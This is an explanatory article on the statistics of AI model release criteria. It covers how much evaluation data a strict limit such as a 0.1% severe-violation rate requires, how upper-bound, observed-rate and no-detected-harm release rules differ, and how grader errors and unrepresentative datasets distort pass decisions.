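# Using one evaluation dataset for several release criteria: statistical power for the strictest one

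## The release decision and the shared dataset

Before releasing an AI model, a developer normally runs it on a set of test cases and compares the results with requirements fixed beforehand, called release criteria. For example, a developer might require that fewer than 5% of the model's responses break the content policy and that fewer than 0.1% break it severely. Developers often check several criteria on the same dataset, because test cases are expensive and a single response can bear on more than one criterion. A dataset that is large enough for one criterion may be too small for another, since rare failures take far more test cases to rule out than common ones.

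In this example, a hypothetical team wants to release a version of its model, called the candidate. The candidate answers each prompt, or item, in a dataset once, and graders check every response for violations of the content policy. Each release criterion has a limit, which is the highest failure rate it allows. The limit is 5% for violations of any kind (criterion A), 1% for serious violations (criterion B) and 0.1% for severe violations (criterion C). A severe violation also counts as a serious one, and both count towards A. The team releases the candidate only if it meets all three criteria. All figures for this team are calculated from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures when items fail independently at a fixed rate.

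Requiring all three is a natural choice when each requirement is mandatory. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, analyses rules that allow a model to be released after failing some of its tests, and explicitly reserves mandatory requirements for checks that the model must always pass. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a working gate of this kind for a small model trained on tasks it sets itself. A new version must pass four checks, one of which is that accuracy on every earlier release's held-out questions may not drop by more than five percentage points. An unmeasured check counts as a failure, a rule closely related to the central difficulty with criterion C.

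### What a test adds to an observed rate

Suppose the candidate answers 300 prompts and the graders find 12 violations. The observed rate is 4%, below the 5% limit. Should the team conclude that the candidate meets criterion A?

The 300 prompts are a sample from a far larger population, which is what the team mainly cares about and what release criteria almost always concern. Another 300 from that population would have produced a different count. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes test questions as draws from an unseen "question universe", so the observed score depends partly on which questions happen to be drawn. *New Report* (2026), a summary by the US standards agency NIST of its work on statistical models for evaluation, likewise separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions.

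A model whose true violation rate is exactly 5% would show 12 or fewer violations in 300 about 26% of the time, so 12 violations are weak evidence that the candidate is below the limit. It would show nine or fewer 6.5% of the time, and eight or fewer 3.4% of the time. To have at most a 5% chance of passing such a model, the team has to allow no more than eight violations, an observed rate of 2.7%.

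A statistical test turns this reasoning into a rule. We assume that the candidate violates the criterion, and pass it only if the results would be improbable on that assumption. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) frames the certification of language models as such a test, of whether the true failure rate exceeds a chosen threshold. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the same approach to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and find that several widely cited evaluations had too little data to support the claims based on them.

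In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an updated model whose true average score fell by 0.022, slightly more than the 0.02 its release criterion allowed. With 512 examples, a rule based only on the observed change released the model in 41% of trials, while an exact test released it in 2.9%.

The 5% in these examples is the significance level, the highest probability the team accepts of a test passing a candidate that violates its criterion. The tests are one-sided because the team only needs evidence that the rate is below the limit. An upper confidence bound expresses the same evidence as a rate, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at the chosen confidence level, here 95%. No failures in 300 items gives a bound of 0.99%, and a single failure raises it to 1.57%. The candidate passes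 when the bound is below the limit, so one serious violation in 300 items is enough to fail criterion B.

The team can err by releasing a candidate that violates at least one criterion (a false release) or by holding back one that meets them all (a false rejection). Requiring every test to pass guards only against false release, as Pollanen points out. A team that considers only that error can end up rejecting almost every candidate.

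The other error is failing a candidate that is better than the limit. A test's power is the probability that it passes such a candidate, given a stated true failure rate, and it depends heavily on that rate. On 300 items, a candidate whose true rate of serious violations is 0.5%, half the limit, passes criterion B only 22% of the time. At 0.2%, it passes 55% of the time. Even a candidate with a fifth of the allowed rate therefore fails nearly half the time, and its failure is weak evidence about whether it is safe to release.

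In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reserves "power" for detecting a difference between two models and uses "certification" for showing that one model's failure rate is below a limit. By Kaur's figures, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to certify a model against a 1% limit, but an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model.

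### Why one dataset serves every criterion

Writing items can be the largest expense. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, would cost at least $500,000 to write and validate at 30 tasks per occupation. The estimate is rough and assumes five expert reviews per task at 109 minutes each, or about 12,000 hours of professional time. The same paper puts the cost of its own machine-generated benchmark, which has at least 50 items for each of 43 occupations, at under $1,000. But a team that needs experts to write or check its prompts will not want to do that work three times.

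Running the model costs money too, especially when each item is a long task with many steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that, on a public leaderboard of software agents, running one agent through one benchmark once cost from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200. A chat prompt costs much less, but a team testing a 0.1% limit needs thousands of them.

Sharing a dataset also saves grading work, because a grader who has read a response can judge several things about it at once. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports 5,000 labels from 1,250 records, because each record received a severity level in four categories of harm. The team with three criteria gains even more from one reading, because a single severity grade decides whether the response counts against A, B or C. Adding criterion C to a dataset that already serves A and B therefore takes almost no extra work.

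A team can easily add a criterion to a shared dataset without adding any items. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to balance power against cost and, where possible, to use a power analysis to choose the number of items. A shared dataset has one number of items but a different power for each criterion, so choosing that number for criterion A does not ensure enough power for criterion C.

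### The same zero under two limits

Suppose the candidate answers 300 prompts and the graders find four violations, none of them serious. That counts as four failures for criterion A and none for B or C. The candidate passes A, which allows up to eight violations. The results for B and C look equally clean.

The results support the claim that the candidate meets criterion B better than the claim that it meets criterion C. A model with a true serious violation rate of exactly 1% would produce no serious violations in 300 prompts only 4.9% of the time, so finding none is good evidence that the candidate is below B's limit. A model with a true severe violation rate of exactly 0.1% would produce no severe violations 74% of the time, and even a model at 0.5%, five times C's limit, would produce none 22% of the time. Every severe violation is also a serious one, so the third line of the results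 follows from the second and adds no new observation.

Kaur finds the same gap in public test sets. A test with no observed failures needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of certifying a model with a 1% failure rate below 5%, and 2,995 prompts if the failure rate is 0.1%. A model that fails on one request in a thousand would complete StrongREJECT, a widely used set of 313 harmful requests, without a failure 73.1% of the time. Readers often cannot check published results this way. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by frontier developers, Kaur found only one measurement reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

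Limits as low as 0.1% occur in practice. MLCommons, an industry consortium, reserves the top grade of its AILuminate safety benchmark for systems with fewer than 0.1% violating responses, and the official test has 12,000 private prompts per language. That is ample for measuring the overall rate. But the benchmark also grades twelve hazard categories separately, and an even split would leave 1,000 prompts for each. A system with a true violation rate of exactly 0.1% in one category would show no violations there 37% of the time.

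The strictest criterion is the one with the lowest power at the planned dataset size, and it needs the most attention. For the team with 300 prompts, this is criterion C by a wide margin. The table assumes a good candidate, whose true failure rate on each criterion is one fifth of the limit.

| Criterion | Limit | True rate | Most failures that pass | Power on 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, any violation | 5% | 1% | 8 | 99.6% |
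| B, serious | 1% | 0.2% | 0 | 54.8% |
| C, severe | 0.1% | 0.02% | no result passes | 0% |

Even zero severe violations in 300 items would be too likely at a true rate of 0.1% to meet the 5% significance level. So although the team has graded 300 responses for criterion C, it has not tested that criterion for the purposes of the release decision.

The strictest criterion isn't necessarily the one with the lowest limit, because power also depends on how far the candidate's true rate is below the limit. Suppose the team has 3,000 prompts and a candidate with true rates of 0.8% for serious violations and 0.01% for severe ones. The candidate has a 74% chance of passing C but only a 24% chance of passing B, because its rate of serious violations is proportionally much closer to the limit. B is then the strictest criterion, even though its limit is ten times as high as C's.

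### Three kinds of reuse

Running multiple tests usually produces more false alarms and calls for a correction. Whether this applies to three tests on one dataset depends on what the team is reusing the data for, and people often confuse three different practices.

The hypothetical team releases a candidate only if it passes the separate test for every criterion, a rule statisticians call an intersection-union test. If the candidate violates C, it passes the test for C at most 5% of the time, and its results on A and B cannot raise its chance of release above that. The same holds whichever criterion it violates, so the chance of a false release stays at or below 5% with no correction. Zhang and colleagues set out the proof for model releases, which applies even when the tests are not independent, as when they all grade the same responses. The proof does require each test to keep to its own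 significance level. A team that passes C whenever 300 responses contain no failures breaks that condition, since a model at the limit passes 74% of the time. A good candidate must pass all three tests, so its joint power, the probability of doing so, can be no higher than its power on the strictest criterion and is often lower.

Testing several candidates on one dataset increases the risk of releasing a bad one. If a team tests twenty versions and releases any that passes, each bad version has its own chance of passing by luck. *ProxyGuard* (2026), which concerns audits of mechanisms for releasing data, reports a study with 20 candidates and three requirements. Testing each separately led to the approval of an invalid candidate in 44% of trials, compared with 1.9% after a standard correction for multiple tests. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026)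 explain that picking the luckiest of several candidates and testing over many rounds would cause errors even with fresh data each time. Reusing the same items adds another problem. When developers build later candidates in response to earlier results on those items, the candidates come to fit them, and the ordinary corrections no longer suffice. So a dataset that is safe to use for three criteria on one fixed candidate may not be safe to reuse on that candidate's successor.

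The remaining practice is to use the same items for development and for the release test. A team that has adjusted its model, system prompt or grading rules until the results on these prompts looked good can no longer treat the prompts as a fresh sample. NAAIMES counts failing to separate tuning data from the data behind the final results among the "most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out what a model can do. That guidance covers capability tests and not safeguard tests, but the reasoning applies directly to both. MLCommons keeps its 12,000 official prompts private and publishes another 12,000 for practice. *TestPrism* (2026), which is about evaluating software tests, reserves 100 tasks for release validation, separate from the 100 for development, and also forbids further search on the same tasks after a failed validation.

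Keeping tuning items separate from release-test items leaves fewer for the release test, which affects the strictest criterion most. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final evaluation. A team with 3,000 prompts has just enough to test criterion C if it finds no severe violations. If it uses three quarters of them for tuning, 750 remain, and finding no severe violations in those gives an upper confidence bound of 0.40%, four times the limit.

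## What too little data does under different release rules

A team with too few prompts still has to decide whether to release the candidate, and the outcome depends on how it worded the criterion. "The severe violation rate must be below 0.1%" describes the model but doesn't specify which outcomes in 300 results would allow release. There are three obvious ways to specify this.

Under an observed-rate rule, the team releases the candidate if the failure rate in the sample is within the limit. Under a no-detected-harm rule, it releases the candidate unless the sample shows a statistically significant violation of the limit. Under an upper-bound rule, it releases the candidate only if the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is below the limit. The team used an upper-bound rule when it allowed at most eight violations in 300 prompts for criterion A.

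### The same 300 prompts under each rule

Suppose the candidate's true rate of severe violations is 0.5%, five times the limit for criterion C, and the team has 300 prompts.

Even one severe violation in 300 is an observed rate of 0.33%, which is over the limit. So under the observed-rate rule, the team releases the candidate only if it finds none, which happens 22% of the time.

Under the no-detected-harm rule, the team blocks the candidate only if its results would be unlikely for a model exactly at the limit, with a true rate of 0.1%. Such a model would show at least one severe violation in 300 prompts 26% of the time, but two or more only 3.7% of the time, so it takes two violations to be significant. The team therefore releases the candidate if it finds none or one, which happens 56% of the time at the candidate's true rate.

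The candidate never passes the upper-bound rule, because even 300 clean responses are too few to meet criterion C. A good candidate, with a true rate of 0.02%, can't pass it either, though it would pass the observed-rate rule 94% of the time and the no-detected-harm rule 99.8% of the time. Too little data can therefore cause false releases or false rejections, depending on how the release rule is worded.

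The table gives the probability of release on criterion C for both candidates as the dataset grows.

| Prompts | True rate | Observed-rate rule | No-detected-harm rule | Upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% (violates C) | 61% | 91% | 0% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 22% | 56% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 4% | 26% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.02% (meets C) | 98% | over 99.9% | 0% |
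| 300 | 0.02% | 94% | 99.8% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 98% | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 0.02% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 55% |

Under the no-detected-harm rule, a team improves a bad candidate's chance of release by testing less. Cutting the dataset from 1,000 prompts to 100 raises that chance from 26% to 91%. A team that ran no test would release every candidate under this rule and none under the upper-bound rule.

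The observed-rate rule falls in between. When few failures are expected, a small change in the number of prompts can sharply change the chance of release. A 0.1% limit allows no failures on 999 prompts but one on 1,000, which raises the bad candidate's chance of release from 0.7% to 4.0%.

The rules also differ on criterion A, for which 300 prompts are a reasonable number. The upper-bound rule allows up to 8 violations, the observed-rate rule 15, and the no-detected-harm rule 21. Under the no-detected-harm rule, a team could therefore release a candidate with an observed violation rate of 7% when the limit is 5%. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass under the three rules 3.4%, 57% and 95% of the time, respectively.

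### Who has to prove what

The no-detected-harm rule and the upper-bound rule use the same kind of test, but the first assumes that the candidate meets the criterion until the data show otherwise, and the second assumes that it doesn't. A small dataset rarely overturns either assumption, so with little data the first rule usually passes the candidate and the second usually rejects it.

Regulators of contaminated land face this choice when they decide whether a former nuclear site is clean enough to release. The *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026), which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote with three other federal agencies, covers both versions. Surveyors may assume that a site exceeds the release criteria until measurements show that it complies, or that it complies until measurements show that it doesn't. Too few samples lead to unnecessary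 clean-up under the first assumption and to the release of contaminated sites under the second. EPA also points out that a low significance level protects the public from a wrongful release only if surveyors start by assuming that the site fails. If they start by assuming that it passes, a low level protects the owner from a wrongful refusal.

What a developer means by "tested for severe violations at the 5% level" depends on the release rule. Under the upper-bound rule, it means that a model violating the limit had at most a 5% chance of passing. Under the no-detected-harm rule, it means that a model meeting the limit had at most a 5% chance of failing, which doesn't guarantee that a model violating the limit had a low chance of passing.

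Medical statisticians have warned for decades against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) considered misreadings of non-significant results a far greater problem than significant results with no clinical importance. The tutorial *Establishing Equivalence or Non-Inferiority in Clinical Trials* calls it inadmissible to conclude that two treatments are equivalent because a conventional test found no significant difference between them.

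Drug trials avoid the mistake with non-inferiority testing, which applies the upper-bound rule to a comparison. Investigators set the non-inferiority margin in advance. This is the largest loss they would accept relative to an existing treatment. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference and conclude that the new treatment is non-inferior only if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses a two-sided 95% interval, which limits the chance of wrongly concluding non-inferiority to 2.5%. The hypothetical team's one-sided 5% corresponds to a two-sided 90% interval. The guideline applies the same method to safety, to show that a treatment doesn't raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount.

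A release criterion such as "accuracy may fall by no more than five points from the previous version" sets a non-inferiority margin. The same reasoning applies to criterion C, although it compares the model with a fixed limit instead of an older model.

A team has to set its margin before it sees its results, because afterwards it can always find a margin that they satisfy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), which compares models that predict heart disease, fixed its margin before computing anything, at 0.005 AUROC (a measure of how well a model ranks ill people above healthy ones). The paper justifies this margin as smaller than any difference likely to matter, about a tenth of the effect under study, and similar to the variation between training runs. The last reason is the weakest, because how much results vary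 has no bearing on how large a loss is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues advise teams to base tolerances on what matters in the application, not on the observed uncertainty of the candidate they hope to release.

*The Copy Ceiling* (2026) has a case in which the three rules would give different results. The study tested whether a system that injects material from a curated collection into a language model's prompt harms answers to unrelated questions. The worst case was an unrelated question on which the system injected material by mistake. On 40 such pairs of answers, scored from 0 to 5, the average change was −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.63 to +0.05. The observed change just passes against the study's margin of 0.25. The interval includes zero, so there is no detected harm either. But the interval extends well beyond the margin, so the non-inferiority test fails. The paper reports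 no detected regression, with equivalence not established.

### How often each rule releases a harmful update

Zhang, Wu and Qian compared the three rules for a developer deciding whether to replace a model with an updated version. D̂ is the observed change in average score, ε is the largest loss the developer will tolerate, σ is the standard error of D̂, and z is a multiplier set by the significance level (1.645 for a one-sided 5% test). Higher scores are better, so a harmful change is negative, and the cautious developer looks at the lower end of the confidence interval instead of the upper end.

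- Observed-rate rule: release if D̂ ≥ −ε
- No-detected-harm rule: release if D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε
- Non-inferiority rule: release if D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε

The last two formulas differ only in a sign, so greater uncertainty (a larger σ) makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority rule harder.

In one numerical example with normally distributed errors, an update truly lowers the score by 0.20, four times the tolerated loss of 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the developer releases the update if the observed change is no worse than −0.2145. The true change is slightly better than that, so the probability of release is 0.558. The non-inferiority rule requires an observed change of at least +0.1145, which is more than three standard errors above the true change and has a probability of 0.00083.

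In the same model, quadrupling the number of observations halves the standard error, and the no-detected-harm rule then releases the update about 9% of the time. With a quarter of the original number, it releases the update 81% of the time.

The earlier simulation used a single slice of test cases, on which the update lost 0.022, more than the tolerance of 0.02. Zhang and colleagues also ran it with 8 and 32 slices, which might be languages or types of customer, and applied the same tolerance to each slice. One slice kept the harmful loss, and every other slice gained 0.08. Each slice had 512 observations. The researchers used exact binomial tests instead of the normal formulas for the no-detected-harm and non-inferiority rules, and ran 20,000 trials for each number of slices. The table shows how often the harmful update passed each rule.

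| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-rate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No-detected-harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The 99.7% figure needs careful interpretation because the update exceeded the tolerated loss by only 0.002, and few developers would regret releasing it by mistake. Any rule that seldom blocks acceptable updates will also seldom block one so close to the limit. The normal illustration is more worrying because the loss was four times the tolerance and the update still passed more than half the time.

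### Why correcting for many tests loosens the no-detected-harm rule

In the simulation, the no-detected-harm rule became more permissive as the number of slices grew, although the harmful slice stayed the same, because of the correction for multiple testing. If a developer tests for harm in 32 independent slices at the 5% level, an update exactly at the tolerance in every slice will trigger at least one false alarm about four times in five. *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), guidance from Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, describes the usual remedy, which is to split the significance level across the tests. With 32 slices, each test for harm then runs at about 0.16%.

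This reduces false alarms, but under a no-detected-harm rule only an alarm stops a release, so larger losses can get through. The observed loss needed to block the update rose from about 0.035 with one slice to about 0.047 with 32.

The hypothetical team would see the same effect with just three criteria. If it divided its 5% significance level by three, it would need three severe violations in 300 prompts, rather than two, to block the candidate. The chance of releasing a candidate with five times the allowed rate would rise from 56% to 81%. Someone reading "corrected for multiple comparisons" in a safety report could easily be reassured, because the correction sounds like extra rigour.

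Under the non-inferiority rule, the correction makes the test more cautious, but it isn't needed when one fixed candidate must pass every test. It can also block good updates. In simulations where all eight slices improved slightly, dividing the significance level by eight cut the release rate from 69% to 16%.

### The case for each rule

The observed-rate rule is easy to explain and favours neither release nor rejection. It works well when the dataset is so large that chance matters little, as with 3,000 prompts and true rates of 0.5% and 0.02%. It is also reasonable when a false release and a false rejection would be about equally harmful. Its weakness is that nobody chooses its error rates, which depend on how many prompts the team has.

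The upper-bound rule keeps the chance of a false release at or below the chosen level however small the dataset is, but with little data it also blocks good models. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens using an update that improved every slice by 0.01. With 512 observations per slice, the non-inferiority rule released the update 96% of the time when there was one slice and only 24% of the time when there were 32. With 128 observations in each of 32 slices, it almost never released the update. In their small experiment with real digit-recognition models, every proposed update failed for lack of data.

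Withholding a good model can also do harm. If the current model produces severe violations at a rate of 0.5% and its replacement at 0.02%, each month of delay exposes users to 25 times as many severe violations as the replacement would produce. Zhang and colleagues accept that a valid test can reject many good candidates, but they don't think this justifies switching to the no-detected-harm rule. They recommend more informative data, a defensible tolerance, a better candidate, or keeping the existing model. Keeping the existing model is safe under a criterion that compares the candidate with it, since a model can't be worse than itself. It is less safe under a fixed limit such as C, which the existing model may never have met.

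The upper-bound rule also doesn't protect against a test that can't detect failures. The European Medicines Agency warns that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely. Suppose the team has 3,000 prompts and a candidate with a true severe violation rate of 0.15%. With perfect graders, the candidate passes 1.1% of the time. If the graders miss half of the severe violations, it passes 10.5% of the time, about twice the error rate the team thought it had accepted.

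The no-detected-harm rule works well for alarms. A developer that checks every nightly build, or watches a model already in use, would soon ignore an alarm that went off whenever data were scarce. The rule also suits cases where holding back a good model is clearly the worse error. EPA's procedure is to work out which error has more severe consequences near the limit and choose the starting assumption accordingly.

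Presuming that a model complies unless the data show otherwise needs stronger justification when it is the final release rule. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual, Revision 2* (2022) supported presuming that a site complies only where the opposite presumption is infeasible, which happens when the limit is close to zero. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a requirement of no severe violations at all, since no finite number of clean responses can prove a rate of zero. The Board added that if a survey finds no violation, the surveyors must then show that the survey had enough power to detect a site that should have failed. Without that check, the Board saw a risk of an "owner-friendly" bias.

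With 300 prompts, the hypothetical team would fail such a check badly. Under the no-detected-harm rule, it would have a 20% chance of releasing a model with a severe violation rate of 1%, which is ten times the limit. It would have a 95% chance of detecting the problem only if the true rate were at least 1.57%. To have the same chance of detecting a rate of 0.5%, it would need about 1,830 prompts. The Board made the same point about radiation surveys, that changing the starting assumption doesn't by itself make the sample size feasible. The planners also have to accept a wider gap between the level they allow and the level they can reliably detect.

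Criterion C doesn't meet the Board's conditions. Its limit is above zero, about 3,000 prompts are enough to make a pass possible, and the team would rather delay a good model than release one that commits severe violations. The team therefore applies the upper-bound rule to all three criteria, and a candidate "passes" a test only if it passes under that rule. With too few prompts, the team can't release the candidate, so it has a reason to collect more.

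## Checking that the dataset fits every criterion

Suppose the team has collected 3,000 prompts, just enough to pass criterion C if the graders find no severe violations. A pass is only meaningful if the prompts are a random sample of the requests the limit covers and the grades are correct. More prompts of the same kind won't fix a biased sample or incorrect grades, so the team should check for both problems before it calculates power.

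### Which requests the limit covers

The team's limits apply to the requests that users will actually send, so a set of adversarial prompts, written to provoke violations, can't show whether the candidate meets them. Suppose 1% of real requests are adversarial, and the candidate commits a severe violation on 5% of those and on 0.01% of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.06%, which meets criterion C. On a purely adversarial dataset, its rate would be 5%, fifty times the limit.

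A hard dataset can also make a model look better than it is, because it may leave out whole kinds of requests. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that commonly used safety datasets consist mostly of short, single-turn English prompts with repetitive wording. Good results on such prompts are weak evidence about how a model behaves in long conversations or other languages.

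Some developers test both difficult and ordinary prompts and report the results separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has results on prompts built around cases that earlier models handled badly, with a warning that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". To estimate the rates in ordinary use, OpenAI took past conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the last response, and graded the results automatically. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. The sample excludes users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. It also excludes conversations with images, so a limit that covers image requests would need other items.

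The criterion also has to specify its unit, such as turns or conversations. If a model commits a severe violation in 0.01% of turns, and violations are independent across turns, then about 0.1% of its ten-turn conversations contain one. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) measure harmful content on Pinterest as a share of views instead of posts, because a post may reach many people or nobody. The hypothetical team counts single responses, and its prompts are a random sample of its users' requests.

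### The fixed benchmark and the wider population

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed items, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set of similar items. The same distinction applies to failure rates.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy have much the same estimate but different uncertainty. The uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes only from the model answering the same item differently across runs, and enough repeated runs remove it. Generalized accuracy also depends on which items are in the dataset, so its confidence intervals are wider. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the item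 results by the square root of the number of items, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

Suppose the candidate always gives the same response to the same prompt and produces no severe violations on the 3,000 prompts. Its severe violation rate on that benchmark is exactly zero. But a release criterion usually concerns the rate in the wider population, for which the upper confidence bound is still 0.0998%. The benchmark result is enough by itself only when the requirement covers just the listed items, for example when a model must refuse each of 200 named requests.

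Generalized accuracy describes performance only on items similar to those tested. A result on 3,000 adversarial prompts generalizes to other adversarial prompts, but it doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary traffic, however narrow its confidence interval is.

### How many items could produce the failure

Many requests in random traffic, such as those for recipes or spreadsheet formulas, are very unlikely to lead to a severe violation. Suppose only 300 of the team's 3,000 prompts could plausibly lead to one. Is the denominator for criterion C then 300 or 3,000?

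If the limit applies to all responses, the denominator is 3,000, but nearly all the evidence comes from the 300 risky prompts. With no severe violations among them, the upper bound on their failure rate is 0.99%. If risky requests make up a tenth of traffic, that amounts to 0.099% of all responses, almost the same as the bound from the full 3,000. The result therefore depends on the dataset having the same share of risky prompts as real traffic. If they make up a fifth of real traffic, the bound rises to 0.2%.

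If the limit applies only to responses to risky requests, the denominator is 300 and the bound is ten times the limit. The team would need about 30,000 randomly sampled prompts to get 2,995 risky ones, unless it oversampled risky prompts.

Either denominator is reasonable. A limit on all responses caps how often users in general encounter a severe violation, but it lets a model fail on 1% of risky requests if those are a tenth of traffic. The model can also exceed this limit after release if more users send risky requests. A limit on risky requests is less sensitive to such changes, but someone has to decide, before seeing the responses, which requests count as risky. The team keeps criterion C as a limit on all responses.

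A large benchmark may have few items that are relevant to a given criterion. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) uses MedAgentBench, a set of 300 physician-written tasks for AI agents that use electronic health records. Only three of the tasks require the agent to order medication. An agent that got all three right could still have a failure rate of up to 63% on such orders. Ghafouri added 15 medication tasks, and a clean result on all 18 would lower the bound to 15%, which is still far too high for any plausible safety limit.

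### Whether every response can be graded

Sharing a dataset across criteria saves work only if the grades include the information needed to test each one. A team that recorded only "violation" or "no violation" could test criterion A but not B or C.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a more complex failure of this kind in the evaluation of an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated grader scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalization. Human reviewers confirmed 30 recurring problems, and the grader had no category for half of them, such as errors in keeping track of the cart or handling allergies. The grader often detected these problems anyway. It wrote 114 notes describing faults in the cart or the order confirmation, and scored 113 of them under brand voice. The separate pass/fail check did not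 use those scores and tested only for crashes and a few fixed rules. In one batch of 100 conversations, it reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Graders also need enough information about each run to detect errors that don't change the final answer. In Ghafouri's experiments, an agent that skipped a required laboratory check could still give the correct final answer, and MedAgentBench's own grader passed all 38 such cases. Automated graders given only the final answer couldn't detect errors that left it unchanged, and they also flagged 56% of the correct runs. Detection improved greatly when they were also given the agent's actions and the records it had received.

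Missing grades are also a problem because they may be concentrated among the failures. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark for language models, one grader's safety filter disproportionately blocked it from judging violating responses. If the hypothetical team dropped such responses, it would remove the failures it was looking for. Dropping six would also leave only 2,994 responses, one too few to pass criterion C. It is safer to have people grade these responses and to count any that remain ungraded as failures.

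### Keeping the items independent

The items must not have shaped the model, the grader or the limits. Developers can contaminate a test by accidentally including its items in training data. A NIST evaluation programme announced in July 2026 therefore keeps its test data away from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment evaluations it had constructed after training. Items that didn't exist during training can't have influenced it.

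The bias from choosing a grader on the release items is easier to overlook. Suppose the team tries five prompts for its automated grader on those items and keeps the one whose results look most sensible. That prompt may be the one that misses the most violations. *Noisy but Valid* advises choosing the grader on separate data or correcting for the number of graders tried.

An earlier model can also influence the choice of items, which makes comparisons unfair. Suppose the old model fails at random on 10% of prompts, and the team builds a dataset from the prompts on which it failed. A new model that behaves identically will fail on only 10% of these, which looks like a large improvement over the old model's recorded failure rate of 100%.

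### False flags and missed violations

A grader can wrongly flag a good response or miss a real violation. Let θ be the true violation rate, r the share of real violations that the grader catches (its sensitivity) and f the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. The expected share of flagged responses is

m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

When violations are rare, nearly all responses are good, so even a small false-flag rate f can account for most flags. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true violation rate of 0.1%, a false-flag rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false.

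Suppose the team's grader wrongly flags 0.2% of good responses as severe violations. Even a flawless candidate would receive about six false flags in 3,000 responses. Criterion C allows none, so the candidate would pass only 0.25% of the time. For it to pass 80% of the time, the grader could wrongly flag no more than about one good response in 13,000.

The same false-flag rate has little effect on the other criteria. Criterion A allows 130 violations in 3,000 responses, and criterion B allows 20. A good candidate with a true serious violation rate of 0.2% would still pass B about 99% of the time.

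Missed violations make a model look safer than it is. If the grader catches only 70% of severe violations, a measured upper bound of 0.1% corresponds to an upper bound of about 0.14% on the true rate. The team could make up for this by requiring 4,279 clean responses instead of 2,995, but only if it knew the grader's sensitivity.

A grader that never flagged anything would also produce the clean result that criterion C requires. Zhang, Wang and Lei reach the same conclusion about their coffee-ordering agent. When a grader reports no failures, nobody can bound the true failure rate without independent human data.

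How far a grader's false positives and false negatives cancel out depends on the true rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a grader with 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which together shifted the measured rate by only four percentage points. But *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that raw scores tend to be too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For example, a grader that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of good responses gives the right rate when a third of responses are violations. When the true rate is 0.1%, the measured rate is 5.1%.

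### Correcting for a grader's errors

If the team knows r and f, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978), which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to automated graders. It works best when the measured rate is well above the false-flag rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to correct rates from a grader that judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper. The grader had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false-flag rate of 3.2%. The correction changed measured rates near 20% by less than one percentage point and had its largest effect on rates of 5–8%.

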